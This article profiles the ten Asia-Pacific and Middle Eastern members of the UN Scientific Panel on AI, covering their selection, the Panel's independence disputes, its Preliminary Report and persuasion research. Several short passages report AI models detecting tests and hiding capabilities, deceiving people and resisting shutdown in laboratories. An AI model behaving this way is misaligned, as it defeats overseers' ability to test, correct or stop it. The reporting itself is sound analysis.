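# Asia-Pacific and Middle Eastern members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI

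## The Panel and its members from Asia and the Middle East

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI for the member states of the United Nations. The UN General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its first members in February 2026. Ten of the 40 are nationals of states in the Asia-Pacific Group, one of the five groups the UN uses to organize its member states for elections and appointments. The group includes Iran and the Arab states of the Gulf as well as East, South and Central Asia and the Pacific islands. The ten include a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, the founder of Alibaba's cloud-computing business, a physician, an economist and several computer scientists.

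### Mandate and selection

The UN General Assembly gave the Panel a fairly narrow job in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members synthesise and analyse existing research and publish one summary report a year, which should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can tell governments, for example, that AI developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, but not which law to pass about it. They can also issue shorter thematic briefs, set up working groups and consult outside experts. They present the yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that the Assembly set up in the same resolution. Military AI is outside the mandate, so the Panel left autonomous weapons out of its first publication, and the omission does not indicate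 what any member thinks about them.

The open call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. Three UN bodies then reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, Secretary-General António Guterres said in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The Assembly had told Guterres to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, and to give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominated. He could pick at most two people of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. Guterres announced the list of 40 on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes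 Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

The Assembly voted eight days later. It had adopted the founding resolution by consensus, but this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States also objected that authoritarian governments might influence such international bodies and that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent" way, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, whom it accused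 of close links to Russian state institutions. The UN's summary of the meeting contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

Two governments from the Asia-Pacific Group used the occasion to make requests of the Panel. China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a core issue, and Iran's asked that developing countries be heard. These government positions are not evidence about the Chinese and Iranian nationals on the Panel, who serve in their personal capacity.

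The members' term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference during a review of UN digital policy planned for 2027. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. The Assembly had required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

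### The ten members

The table below follows the short biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page.

| Member | Country | Post | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Ressa (co-chair) | Philippines | Co-founder of the news site Rappler; professor at Columbia University | Journalism, press freedom and information integrity (whether people can find accurate information and tell it from falsehood) |
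| Yutaka Matsuo | Japan | Professor at the University of Tokyo; chair of the Cabinet Office's expert committee on AI strategy | Artificial intelligence |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India | Founding head of the Centre for Responsible AI, IIT Madras | Responsible AI; reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
| Haitao Song | China | None listed | AI technology, policy and industry |
| Jian Wang | China | Director of Zhejiang Lab; founder of Alibaba Cloud | Cloud computing |
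| Leslie Teo | Singapore | Senior director of AI products at AI Singapore | Language models for Southeast Asia; economics |
| Juho Kim | Republic of Korea | Associate professor at KAIST; director of its KIXLAB | Interaction between people and AI |
| Bilal Mateen | Pakistan | Chief AI officer at PATH, a global health organisation | Medicine and digital health |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Machine learning and its social effects |
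| Tuka Alhanai | United Arab Emirates | Research leader at New York University Abu Dhabi; founding partner of the AI firm Ghamut | Machine learning for sensitive human decisions |

The Associated Press described Song as a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute.

The country column records nationality, which is not always where a member works. Heidari appears under Iran but teaches in Pittsburgh. Ressa teaches in New York and runs a newsroom in Manila, and is a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. Two other members appear under the United States, so the limit of two per nationality evidently counts only the country under which the UN lists each person.

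The United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* lists 54 members of the Asia-Pacific Group for election purposes, and only nine of them have a national on the Panel. The United Arab Emirates is the only one of the six Arab Gulf monarchies among the nine. The five Central Asian states and the Pacific island states have no nationals on the Panel, and neither do Indonesia, Bangladesh and Viet Nam, three of the most populous countries in the group. The Assembly asked for "balanced geographic representation" but set no quotas for groups or subregions, so these gaps break no rule.

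Four more members come from countries that many readers would place in the same part of the world: Lior Rokach of Israel, Melahat Bilge Demirköz of Türkiye, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt and Qinghua Lu of Australia. The UN puts all four countries in other groups:

- Egypt belongs to the African states.
- Australia belongs to the Western European and other states, a group that also includes Canada and New Zealand.
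- Israel joined the Western European and other states in May 2000, at first on a temporary basis. It obtained a permanent renewal in 2004. Membership allows it to put forward candidates for UN bodies.
- Türkiye takes part in both the Asia-Pacific and the Western European groups, but for elections it counts only as a member of the Western European one.

### The Preliminary Report

The Panel's first publication is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The members had about three months to write it, and met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They describe it as a baseline for later work. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*, a page that introduces it, the next annual report will go to the second Global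 Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The Panel's central finding is that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and that current safeguards cannot keep up. This leaves governments with what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, because they need evidence to act well, but solid evidence may arrive too late to use.

The case for this rests largely on weaknesses in testing. AI companies know far more about their systems than outsiders do, and government experts mostly see the test data that the companies choose to share. Many standard tests have become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one, and a model may have memorised the answers during training. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and a model that can also deceive might hide a dangerous ability. AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision,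 are even harder to test. The Panel links the gap between capabilities and risk management to possible "catastrophic outcomes", including through malicious use, and notes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It is more reserved on other subjects. For example, it draws no clear conclusion about AI's effect on jobs, and it regards the extent of the risk that AI will help private groups make biological weapons as poorly understood.

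A reader can attribute very little of this text to any one of the ten. In a disclaimer at the front, the members describe the text as a broad consensus and add that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". It would therefore be somewhat surprising if one of the ten thought the central warning baseless, but the disclaimer doesn't show which points a given member would remove or put more strongly. A sentence about AI systems resisting shutdown, for example, can't be attributed to Matsuo or Wang merely because their names appear in the front pages. Evidence of a member's own views has to come from what they have said or written under their own name.

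In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the Panel describes its task as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but mostly presents consensus. (They quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which is stronger than the original, since the original allows a member to endorse all of it.) They also ask why the Panel put so much weight on the most advanced models and on catastrophic risk, and so little on the harms of AI systems already in use. In their view, this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members, whom they do not name. Without an account of how the Panel chose its priorities, an outsider cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

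### The dispute over independence

On paper, the members are well insulated from governments. Each has the status of a UN expert on mission, given to people who carry out a task for the UN without being its staff, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source. The UN states in its FAQ that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s summary for policymakers line by line.

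People disagree about whether that much distance is good. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a June 2026 analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke argues that bodies of this kind have two conflicting needs. Governments will use an assessment only if they think it takes account of their circumstances, but scientists are credible only if they are free to publish what governments dislike. The climate panel manages this tension with elaborate procedures, which mean that each round of reports takes six or seven years. The AI Panel has to report every year, and the Assembly left it to set its own procedures.

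Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, traces this to a disagreement between governments. The developing countries wanted some channel for guiding the Panel and a larger role in nominations, while richer countries opposed any such channel. The resulting resolution was vague. On the day of the appointments, the United Kingdom urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the rules. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method.

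The dispute is also about independence from industry, which Oweke doubts the Panel can secure when four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Going by the UN's list, these are the members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, none of whom is among the ten. The ten have commercial ties of their own, such as Wang's past work at Alibaba and Alhanai's firm. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep these disclosures up to date, but the Assembly did not require anyone to publish them.

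The Panel's secretariat thanks four donors in the Preliminary Report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Matsuo chairs Japan's AI strategy committee. Tucker and colleagues object that the secretariat gives no amounts, does not separate money from help in kind, and mentions no conditions, but they add that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. They also note that the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Unpublished declarations are therefore not unusual. Based on their comparison, I think the lack of any visible committee or rule for handling a conflict once a member has declared it would be more telling.

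 Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to have a committee of this kind, with rules on when a member must step aside.

A sharper accusation followed in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The headline names OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but this does not establish that a donor influenced any finding. The headline and summary concern the Panel as a whole and name none of the ten members discussed here.

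Omidyar Network, one of the Panel's donors, announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in the AI company Anthropic, according to a disclosure by the Guardian newspaper quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet. The disclosure does not include the size of the holding.

Omidyar Network also has a documented past link to one of the ten, Ressa, through her news site Rappler, which announced Omidyar Network as an investor. The investment took the form of Philippine depositary receipts, which let foreign funds put money into Filipino companies that face limits on foreign ownership. It was worth $1.5 million, according to *Omidyar donates $1.5-M investment to 14 Rappler managers* (Dizon, 2018). The Philippine securities regulator ruled that the investment broke the constitutional restrictions on foreign ownership. On 28 February 2018 Omidyar Network announced that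 it had given the receipts to 14 Rappler managers, all Filipino citizens, to remove the basis for the ruling.

The investment went to the company eight years before Ressa joined the Panel, so it is weak grounds for suspecting influence on the Panel's work now. But it does link a co-chair to a donor, and a published declaration of interests could have put that link in context. Neither Oweke nor Tucker and colleagues accuse Ressa, or any of the other nine, of a conflict of interest.

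## Maria Ressa's case for limiting AI now

Ressa came to AI from journalism. She co-founded Rappler in 2012 and still runs it. She shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize with the Russian editor Dmitry Muratov, partly for documenting the power of large technology companies. She argues that AI continues a harm that social media began, and that governments have little time left to pass laws against it. More recently she has also warned about people losing control of AI, though some headlines overstate how much of that warning is in her own words.

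She held two related advisory posts before the Panel's members elected her co-chair in March 2026. In August 2022 Guterres appointed her to the first Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, and she served as its vice-chair. In 2023 she chaired the commission that wrote the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders published on 10 November. The charter is mainly a code under which newsrooms should keep people in charge of editorial decisions, take responsibility for whatever they publish and clearly separate authentic from synthetic material.

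### From social media to AI

Ressa's argument starts with the Philippines in 2016. At a London event in October 2026 hosted by The Nerve, the British news site that published *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), she recalled learning how information operations could use free speech to "pound you into silence". By 2017, she said, women journalists in the Philippines received ten times as many attacks as men.

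She concluded from this that people come to accept a lie as fact if they hear it often enough, according to a United Nations transcript of her presentation of the Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. She said that "without facts, you can't have truth. Without truth, you can't have trust", and that a society without all three has no shared reality and no democracy. She believes that generative AI follows "the same playbook" but is faster, cheaper and more personalised.

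In September she gave Reuters a longer version, which the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo published as *Ganhadora do Nobel da Paz pede leis para limitar avanço da inteligência* (2026). She divided AI's effect on the public into three waves. In the first, social media platforms captured people's attention, polarised societies and isolated individuals. In the second, chatbots exploited the human need for intimacy. The third is AI agents, which act on people's behalf, and she thinks people stand to lose their agency in this wave.

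Ressa doesn't expect the companies to hold back on their own. At the July launch she noted that developers had begun restricting their riskiest models, but only by thresholds they set themselves and no outsider verifies. Restraint therefore depends on "developer goodwill". Later that month she told the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that technology companies will choose humanity's path if nations set no rules, according to Kathpress' *Friedensnobelpreisträgerin fordert Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*.

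Much of this distrust rests on an analogy with social media that fits some AI products better than others. Like a social network, a companion chatbot may earn its company more money when people use it for longer, whereas businesses that buy AI agents mostly want a task finished. Ressa also worries that a few companies and countries make the important decisions, a concern that doesn't depend on addictive design. She pointed out in July that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters.

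Ressa argues for acting now, before the evidence is complete, because some mistakes with AI may be irreversible. She accepts that policy can also fail when governments act without evidence. Opponents of regulation, including US President Donald Trump, argue that it might make the United States lose the technological race to China. Ressa dismissed this argument to Reuters as good public relations. She said China protects its own citizens better than Silicon Valley protects the rest of the world, and gave the age restrictions on the Chinese version of TikTok as an example. The example suggests that a country can restrict a consumer app and still have a strong technology industry, but it provides little evidence about whether limits on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, would make a country lose its lead.

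### What she wants done

Ressa told Reuters that the first step is to hold companies accountable for the harm they have caused. She welcomed the American lawsuits that led Meta to agree to pay up to $18 billion over a decade and to restrict teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. She also praised age limits on social media in Australia and elsewhere, but thinks they don't address the basic flaw, because the features that make young people dependent do the same to adults. She wants companies to remove those features for everyone. She wants citizens to press politicians for laws requiring this, and she presents regulation as a matter of public safety, not free speech.

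Liability fits somewhat awkwardly with her reason for urgency. A court can make a company pay after an injury, and that prospect may make other companies more careful, but neither helps much if the injury is irreversible. The measures she listed in July come earlier in the process: independent testing, national AI safety institutes and incident reporting. She was describing options in the Preliminary Report, and insisted that the Panel was not prescribing policy.

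She also wants public-interest groups to build online places to talk that large technology companies do not control, much as cities build parks. In 2023 Rappler launched one, an app called Rappler Communities, which connects readers with the newsroom and with one another. It runs on Matrix, an open-source, decentralised messaging protocol. Other Philippine news outlets have been invited to join, and Rappler is now extending the model to Southeast Asia.

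One of Ressa's long-standing positions appears almost word for word in the United Nations' Preliminary Report. The Panel writes that the most urgent shift in governance is "from content moderation to system architecture", meaning that rules should cover how companies design and target persuasive systems, not only what individual posts contain. That comes close to a recommendation, which the Panel is supposed to avoid. Ressa called it the strongest directional claim in the text, but she credited the section to other women on the Panel, so the overlap doesn't show that she wrote it.

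### From information integrity to loss of control

Before she joined the Panel, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The statement, which has more than 200 prominent signatories, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that they would forbid outright, but leaves the choice of lines to them. It covers disinformation and the manipulation of individuals, which were already Ressa's subjects, as well as engineered pandemics and the growing difficulty of keeping meaningful human control over AI.

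At the July launch, she gave control of AI as much weight as her older themes. Her three main points were that "pace is not slowing, the power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed". To support the first, she cited Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions on which the best AI scores rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. To support the third, she said that AI systems in laboratories had deceived people and resisted being shut down, and she left the details to Bengio. When she described what keeps her up at night, she returned to poisoned information.

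Ressa told the General Assembly on 19 June that the text would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She reasoned that 40 people who must agree will move towards moderate positions, so the most contested findings need the most evidence. In July she went further and called the result the minimum on which all the members agree. The disclaimer in the Preliminary Report doesn't support this, because under it no member is expected to endorse every point. Seeking consensus can also remove reassuring claims as easily as alarming ones, so the process alone doesn't show that the members are privately more worried than their text suggests.

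In the Reuters interview on 15 September, Ressa warned that people would lose control unless they acted now. She was discussing legislation, so she probably meant society's control over the technology and the companies behind it. Researchers usually use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Ressa has used both ideas and doesn't always separate them. In the same interview she said that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, which suggests that she wasn't warning about superintelligence, or AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task.

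The clearest statements on superintelligence at Ressa's recent events come from Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens* and who appeared on stage with her in London on 5 October. In the extract that The Nerve published, Harari says that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and calls the race to superintelligence unsafe and almost religious. Ressa mostly asks the questions. In one, she mentions whistleblowers who think that people cannot control the models, but she doesn't say whether she agrees. She also asks whether AI development should stop or pause, and Harari answers that "we" do not advocate this, because existing AI can do much good in medicine and transport.

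The two met again at the Social Good Summit in Manila in November. Kiripost's *Manila Summit Warns Against Race to Superintelligence* reports that "Don't race to superintelligence" and "fight back against tech oligarchy" were a central theme of their discussion, but does not attribute either slogan to a speaker. The first repeats Harari's London wording almost exactly, while the second is closer to what Ressa has argued for years. She probably sympathises with both, but neither event provides a statement in her own words on whether superintelligence is near or whether governments should ban it.

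### The evidence on persuasion

Ressa said in July that the slide from lost facts to lost democracy "is not speculation", and that the Preliminary Report includes the evidence. The report's claim that is easiest to check is in section 3.5, which says that AI has become a powerful tool of persuasion. The main study behind that claim is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025).

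The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with statements on one issue, talked to a model and then rated the statements again. In the treatment group, the researchers instructed the model to argue for a set position. They measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion afterwards between this group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

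With only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible, models moved opinion by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then tested what would increase the effect:

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Reward model added to open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
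| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies. A second AI system, the reward model, predicted how far each reply would shift the person's opinion and picked the most promising.

Several of these results support Ressa. A chatbot persuades better than a written message, and for one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. Tuning and instructions can matter more than model size, which fits her view that rules should address how companies design their systems. Most important for her argument, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable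 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The Panel adds that false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

The results give less support to the idea of a "same playbook". Personalisation, which Ressa stresses, added no more than one point under any method, although the researchers gave models only a participant's opinions and basic demographic details, and a company with years of someone's private messages might do better. The most effective technique was for the model to supply a great deal of apparent evidence, some of it wrong, which is quite unlike the repetition and harassment Ressa experienced in the Philippines.

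The Panel's summary somewhat overstates the findings. It reports that post-training, the further training after a model's initial training on text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and that prompting "added another 27%". These are relative gains from separate comparisons, so they can't be added together. The 27% is the difference between 8.34 and 10.60 points, and a small open-weight model went from about 6 points to 9 with a reward model. The Panel also concludes that "virtually anyone" could deploy such influence at scale. But ordinary fine-tuning on successful conversations brought no significant gain, and Hackenburg and colleagues needed 56,283 further conversations to train the reward model that did. A government or a well-funded campaign could collect that many, but most people would need someone to publish a finished reward model.

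Later experiments suggest that the danger extends from opinions to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A short conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, with 14,779 participants across the two. The techniques that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. AI might therefore be better at mobilising supporters than at winning converts. It may also be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI outperformed human persuaders in a comparison that included four world champion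 debaters.

These findings fall short of showing that AI will cause a shared reality to collapse. Participants in the petition experiments were paid to talk to the AI, and the researchers warn that such attention may be hard to obtain elsewhere. In ordinary politics, people can end the conversation, and opponents can use AI too. The Panel itself lists the path from individual conversations to effects on society as "poorly understood" in its section on gaps in the evidence. There is good evidence that AI can persuade people and that tuning it to persuade makes it less truthful. Ressa's conclusion that this leads to the loss of democracy is a plausible extrapolation from what she saw social media do, but she overstated the evidence when she said it wasn't speculation.

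### The dispute over "apocalyptic" rhetoric

On 21 September 2026, six days after the Reuters interview, several Panel members spoke at an event alongside the General Assembly in New York and criticised how some people in the industry talk about AI risk. The news agency AFP asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had warned that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they do and do not know, according to AFP's report in New Vision, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026).

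Ressa was one of the critics, but Barral was not answering her. She complained that people had long treated AI risk either as existential, with "killer robots" on the way, or as something that doesn't really matter. She said the truth was "far more nuanced" and the debate was turning into ideology. AFP also quotes Bengio, but Ressa is the only Panel member from the Asia-Pacific Group in its report.

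Bengio made a similar point, although he is known for taking catastrophic risk seriously. He wanted people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and added that experts disagree about the extrapolations. So it is hard to attribute Barral's remark only to the interests of her employer, Google DeepMind, even though it is one of the companies Ressa wants governments to restrain.

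The members AFP quotes disagreed with people like Coxon mainly about how to talk about AI's risks. None of them said AI could not cause a catastrophe or gave a probability that it would. The underlying factual dispute is over how likely the worst outcomes are and how soon they might come, but AFP's account doesn't show where Barral or Ressa stands.

Ressa's position in New York is compatible with her warning to Reuters, since she can want urgent laws without predicting extinction. It is harder to reconcile with what she told reporters at the July launch, that careful, hedged warnings are quiet by nature and that in today's information system quiet "loses to loud". If she is right, the nuanced discussion she asked for in September will struggle to get the public attention that her plan for new laws depends on.

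## Members close to national AI programmes

Five members from the region work close to AI development, at publicly backed research centres or on committees that advise governments: Yutaka Matsuo in Japan, Balaraman Ravindran in India, Haitao Song and Jian Wang in China, and Leslie Teo in Singapore. Matsuo's role is the easiest to follow because Japan's Cabinet Office publishes summaries of his committee's meetings, with remarks attributed to each member by name.

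### Matsuo and Japan's AI strategy

Matsuo had advised the Japanese government for years before he joined the Panel. The career summary in *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (Matsuo, 2025) lists a seat from 2021 on the council for the government's "new capitalism" economic programme. He became chair of the government's AI Strategy Council in 2023 and of a study group on AI rules in 2024. He has also been an outside director of SoftBank Group since 2019, according to his research group, the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab. SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, whose models are part of what the Panel assesses. This link isn't evidence that SoftBank has influenced his advice.

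The council and the study group laid the groundwork for Japan's AI law. In December 2024 they called for a stronger central command within government, a national strategy and a legal framework that would balance innovation with risk control (The Japan Times, 2024). They wanted to combine existing laws with guidelines that follow international principles, according to a government overview (Foreign Press Center Japan, 2025). In June 2025 the minister in charge told the council that the government had drawn on their interim report for its bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The resulting AI Act set up a headquarters of all cabinet ministers and required a national plan. The Act relies little on compulsion, and companies cooperate voluntarily when the government gathers information about AI under it.

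In an April 2024 roundtable published by the Japan Economic Foundation, Matsuo said that the European Union had taken a strong regulatory position and the United States was focusing on innovation, while Japan and the United Kingdom were striking a balance. He said governments had to make AI policy work for the economy, and thought Japan was doing very well at this. Asked about the technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, he preferred not to start there and talked about industrial productivity, though he expected several more major breakthroughs. The risks he named were ones that engineers can work on, and he said developers should make it clearer what data a model has learned from and build guardrails against dangerous or discriminatory output.

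According to the Boston Global Forum's *Advanced AI Technologies for Government 24/7* (2025), he told a conference a year later that the inner workings of large neural networks were still partly mysterious, though research was gradually revealing them. This matters for the guardrails he wants, because developers can't easily guarantee the behaviour of a system they only partly understand.

Matsuo has chaired the expert committee on AI strategy at Japan's Cabinet Office since September 2025. The attendance list in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025) shows that its members include lawyers, academics and executives from companies such as Sony and NEC. The Cabinet adopted a first national AI plan in December 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) states the aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The committee was discussing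 a revision by April 2026.

At the April meeting Matsuo proposed thinking about strategy along three axes, according to Japan's Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回） 議事概要* (2026):

- how Japan should build its relations with the United States, with middle powers and with the Global South (roughly, developing countries);
- what the government expects of each group at home, from students and start-ups to banks and local authorities;
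- how to fit together the tools of policy, including laws, guidelines, certification and subsidies.

He expected this to produce a strategy that could win globally. So he counts law among the tools, but in April he was talking about competitiveness rather than danger.

Members discussed risk more on 26 June, when several raised cyberattacks, unclear responsibility for what AI agents do, and the possible loss of access to foreign models. Matsuo announced a new working group to examine Japan's AI rules, citing the growing risks around AI and cybersecurity, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回）議事概要* (2026). This looks like a shift from 2024, when he was content with Japan's approach, but its size is hard to judge because he was speaking as chair and the working group may recommend no new law.

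The members left the final handling of the draft plan to Matsuo, and the Cabinet approved it on 14 July. The government presents the plan as an answer to a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026, English translation). Ministers want Japan to "actively adopt agentic AI", including in government, and to secure "AI sovereignty" (Japan's Cabinet Office, *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan*, 2026).

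Thirteen days earlier, the Panel had warned in its Preliminary Report that current oversight can't adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents. Matsuo is named on that report, and he chaired the committee that reviewed the plan. The plan is compatible with the warning if Japan starts with tasks where an agent's mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. But some of the committee's interest in responsibility comes from wanting faster adoption. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the committee, said in June that unclear liability was holding Japanese companies back from using agents. A rule written mainly to reassure those companies might differ considerably from one written mainly to keep agents under control.

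Matsuo is sometimes credited with the more reassuring argument that living things seek power because evolution gave them a drive to survive, and that a machine with intelligence but no life has no such drive. He did not make this argument at the April or June meeting, so it may not be his current view. The argument also does not address the danger that an agent with no urge to dominate may resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task. Some AI systems have already resisted shutdown in the laboratory cases that Ressa cited.

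### Ravindran and India's guidelines

Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025. The committee saw no immediate need for a separate AI law. It proposed that regulators apply existing laws, such as those on data protection, and that companies take voluntary measures. It also wanted a national AI safety institute and a database of AI incidents.

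Ravindran has also represented India on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that Bengio chairs. The second edition, published in February 2026, covers loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons as well as more familiar harms. The advisers comment on drafts but don't control the content, so Ravindran's role doesn't commit him to any particular estimate of catastrophic risk. The guidelines also don't show what he would have written alone.

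The two roles are compatible, because a government can accept that a risk is real and still think existing law is enough for now. But it needs a usable warning before the harm becomes serious. An incident database is good at providing one when small failures come before large ones, as they often do with faulty medical software or biased lending. It is much less useful if the first clear incident is a disaster, or if reporting is voluntary and companies don't disclose their near misses. Ressa, who thinks some mistakes with AI may be irreversible, would presumably find India's approach too slow.

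### Song and Wang in China

Song founded the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2019 with support from the city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he had studied. His team has helped draft more than 100 technical standards, and the institute has helped start more than 20 companies, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026). He co-leads a national working group on standards for humanoid robots and heads China's side of a working group on high-performance computing and AI in BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies. He also leads a centre for industrial AI in Shanghai that cooperates with more than 30 countries and has contributed to proposed international safety requirements for humanoid robots.

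Safety in this sense is mostly an engineering matter. A standard can specify how hard a robot may press against a person or how quickly it must stop, and an inspector can check both. Such standards are easier to enforce than most AI policy, but they don't address the Preliminary Report's central problem, that a model might detect a test and hide its capabilities.

The university also credits Song with "advocating for Chinese perspectives in international AI policy conversations". The university took the text from Song's own institute, so he probably doesn't object to it. The description doesn't specify which perspectives, so it doesn't show that he advocates for the Chinese government's positions.

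Wang has directed Zhejiang Lab since July 2023. His best-known idea is computing as a public service. He was among the first to propose it, according to KenaliTv's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*. In cloud computing, customers rent processing power over the internet instead of buying the machines, somewhat as they draw electricity from a grid.

For a country with few AI chips, this makes access depend on price and contract terms. The country still relies on whoever runs the service, who can raise the price or cut it off. The Panel puts China's share of the computing power in the largest AI clusters at 15%. Together with the American share that Ressa cited, that leaves 10% for everyone else. Dependence on cloud providers worries customers, but it also gives society some control, because providers can notice and stop some kinds of misuse.

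Both men's work fits China's request that the Panel focus on capacity-building, but this doesn't show that either would prioritise it over safety. Fudan University, in *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), interprets their membership as a sign of China's active engagement in UN governance of AI.

### Teo and the languages that AI leaves out

Teo is a former chief economist of GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds. At AI Singapore, a national research programme, he leads SEA-LION, which the United Nations describes as Southeast Asia's largest open-source language model. The project began in 2023, when the leading models had been trained mostly on English text. About 90% of the training text for Llama 2, which Meta released that year, was in English, and about 0.03% was in Indonesian, a language spoken by some 200 million people.

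Newer models handle the region's larger languages much better, but coverage is still very uneven. The United Nations' Preliminary Report estimates that just over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems.

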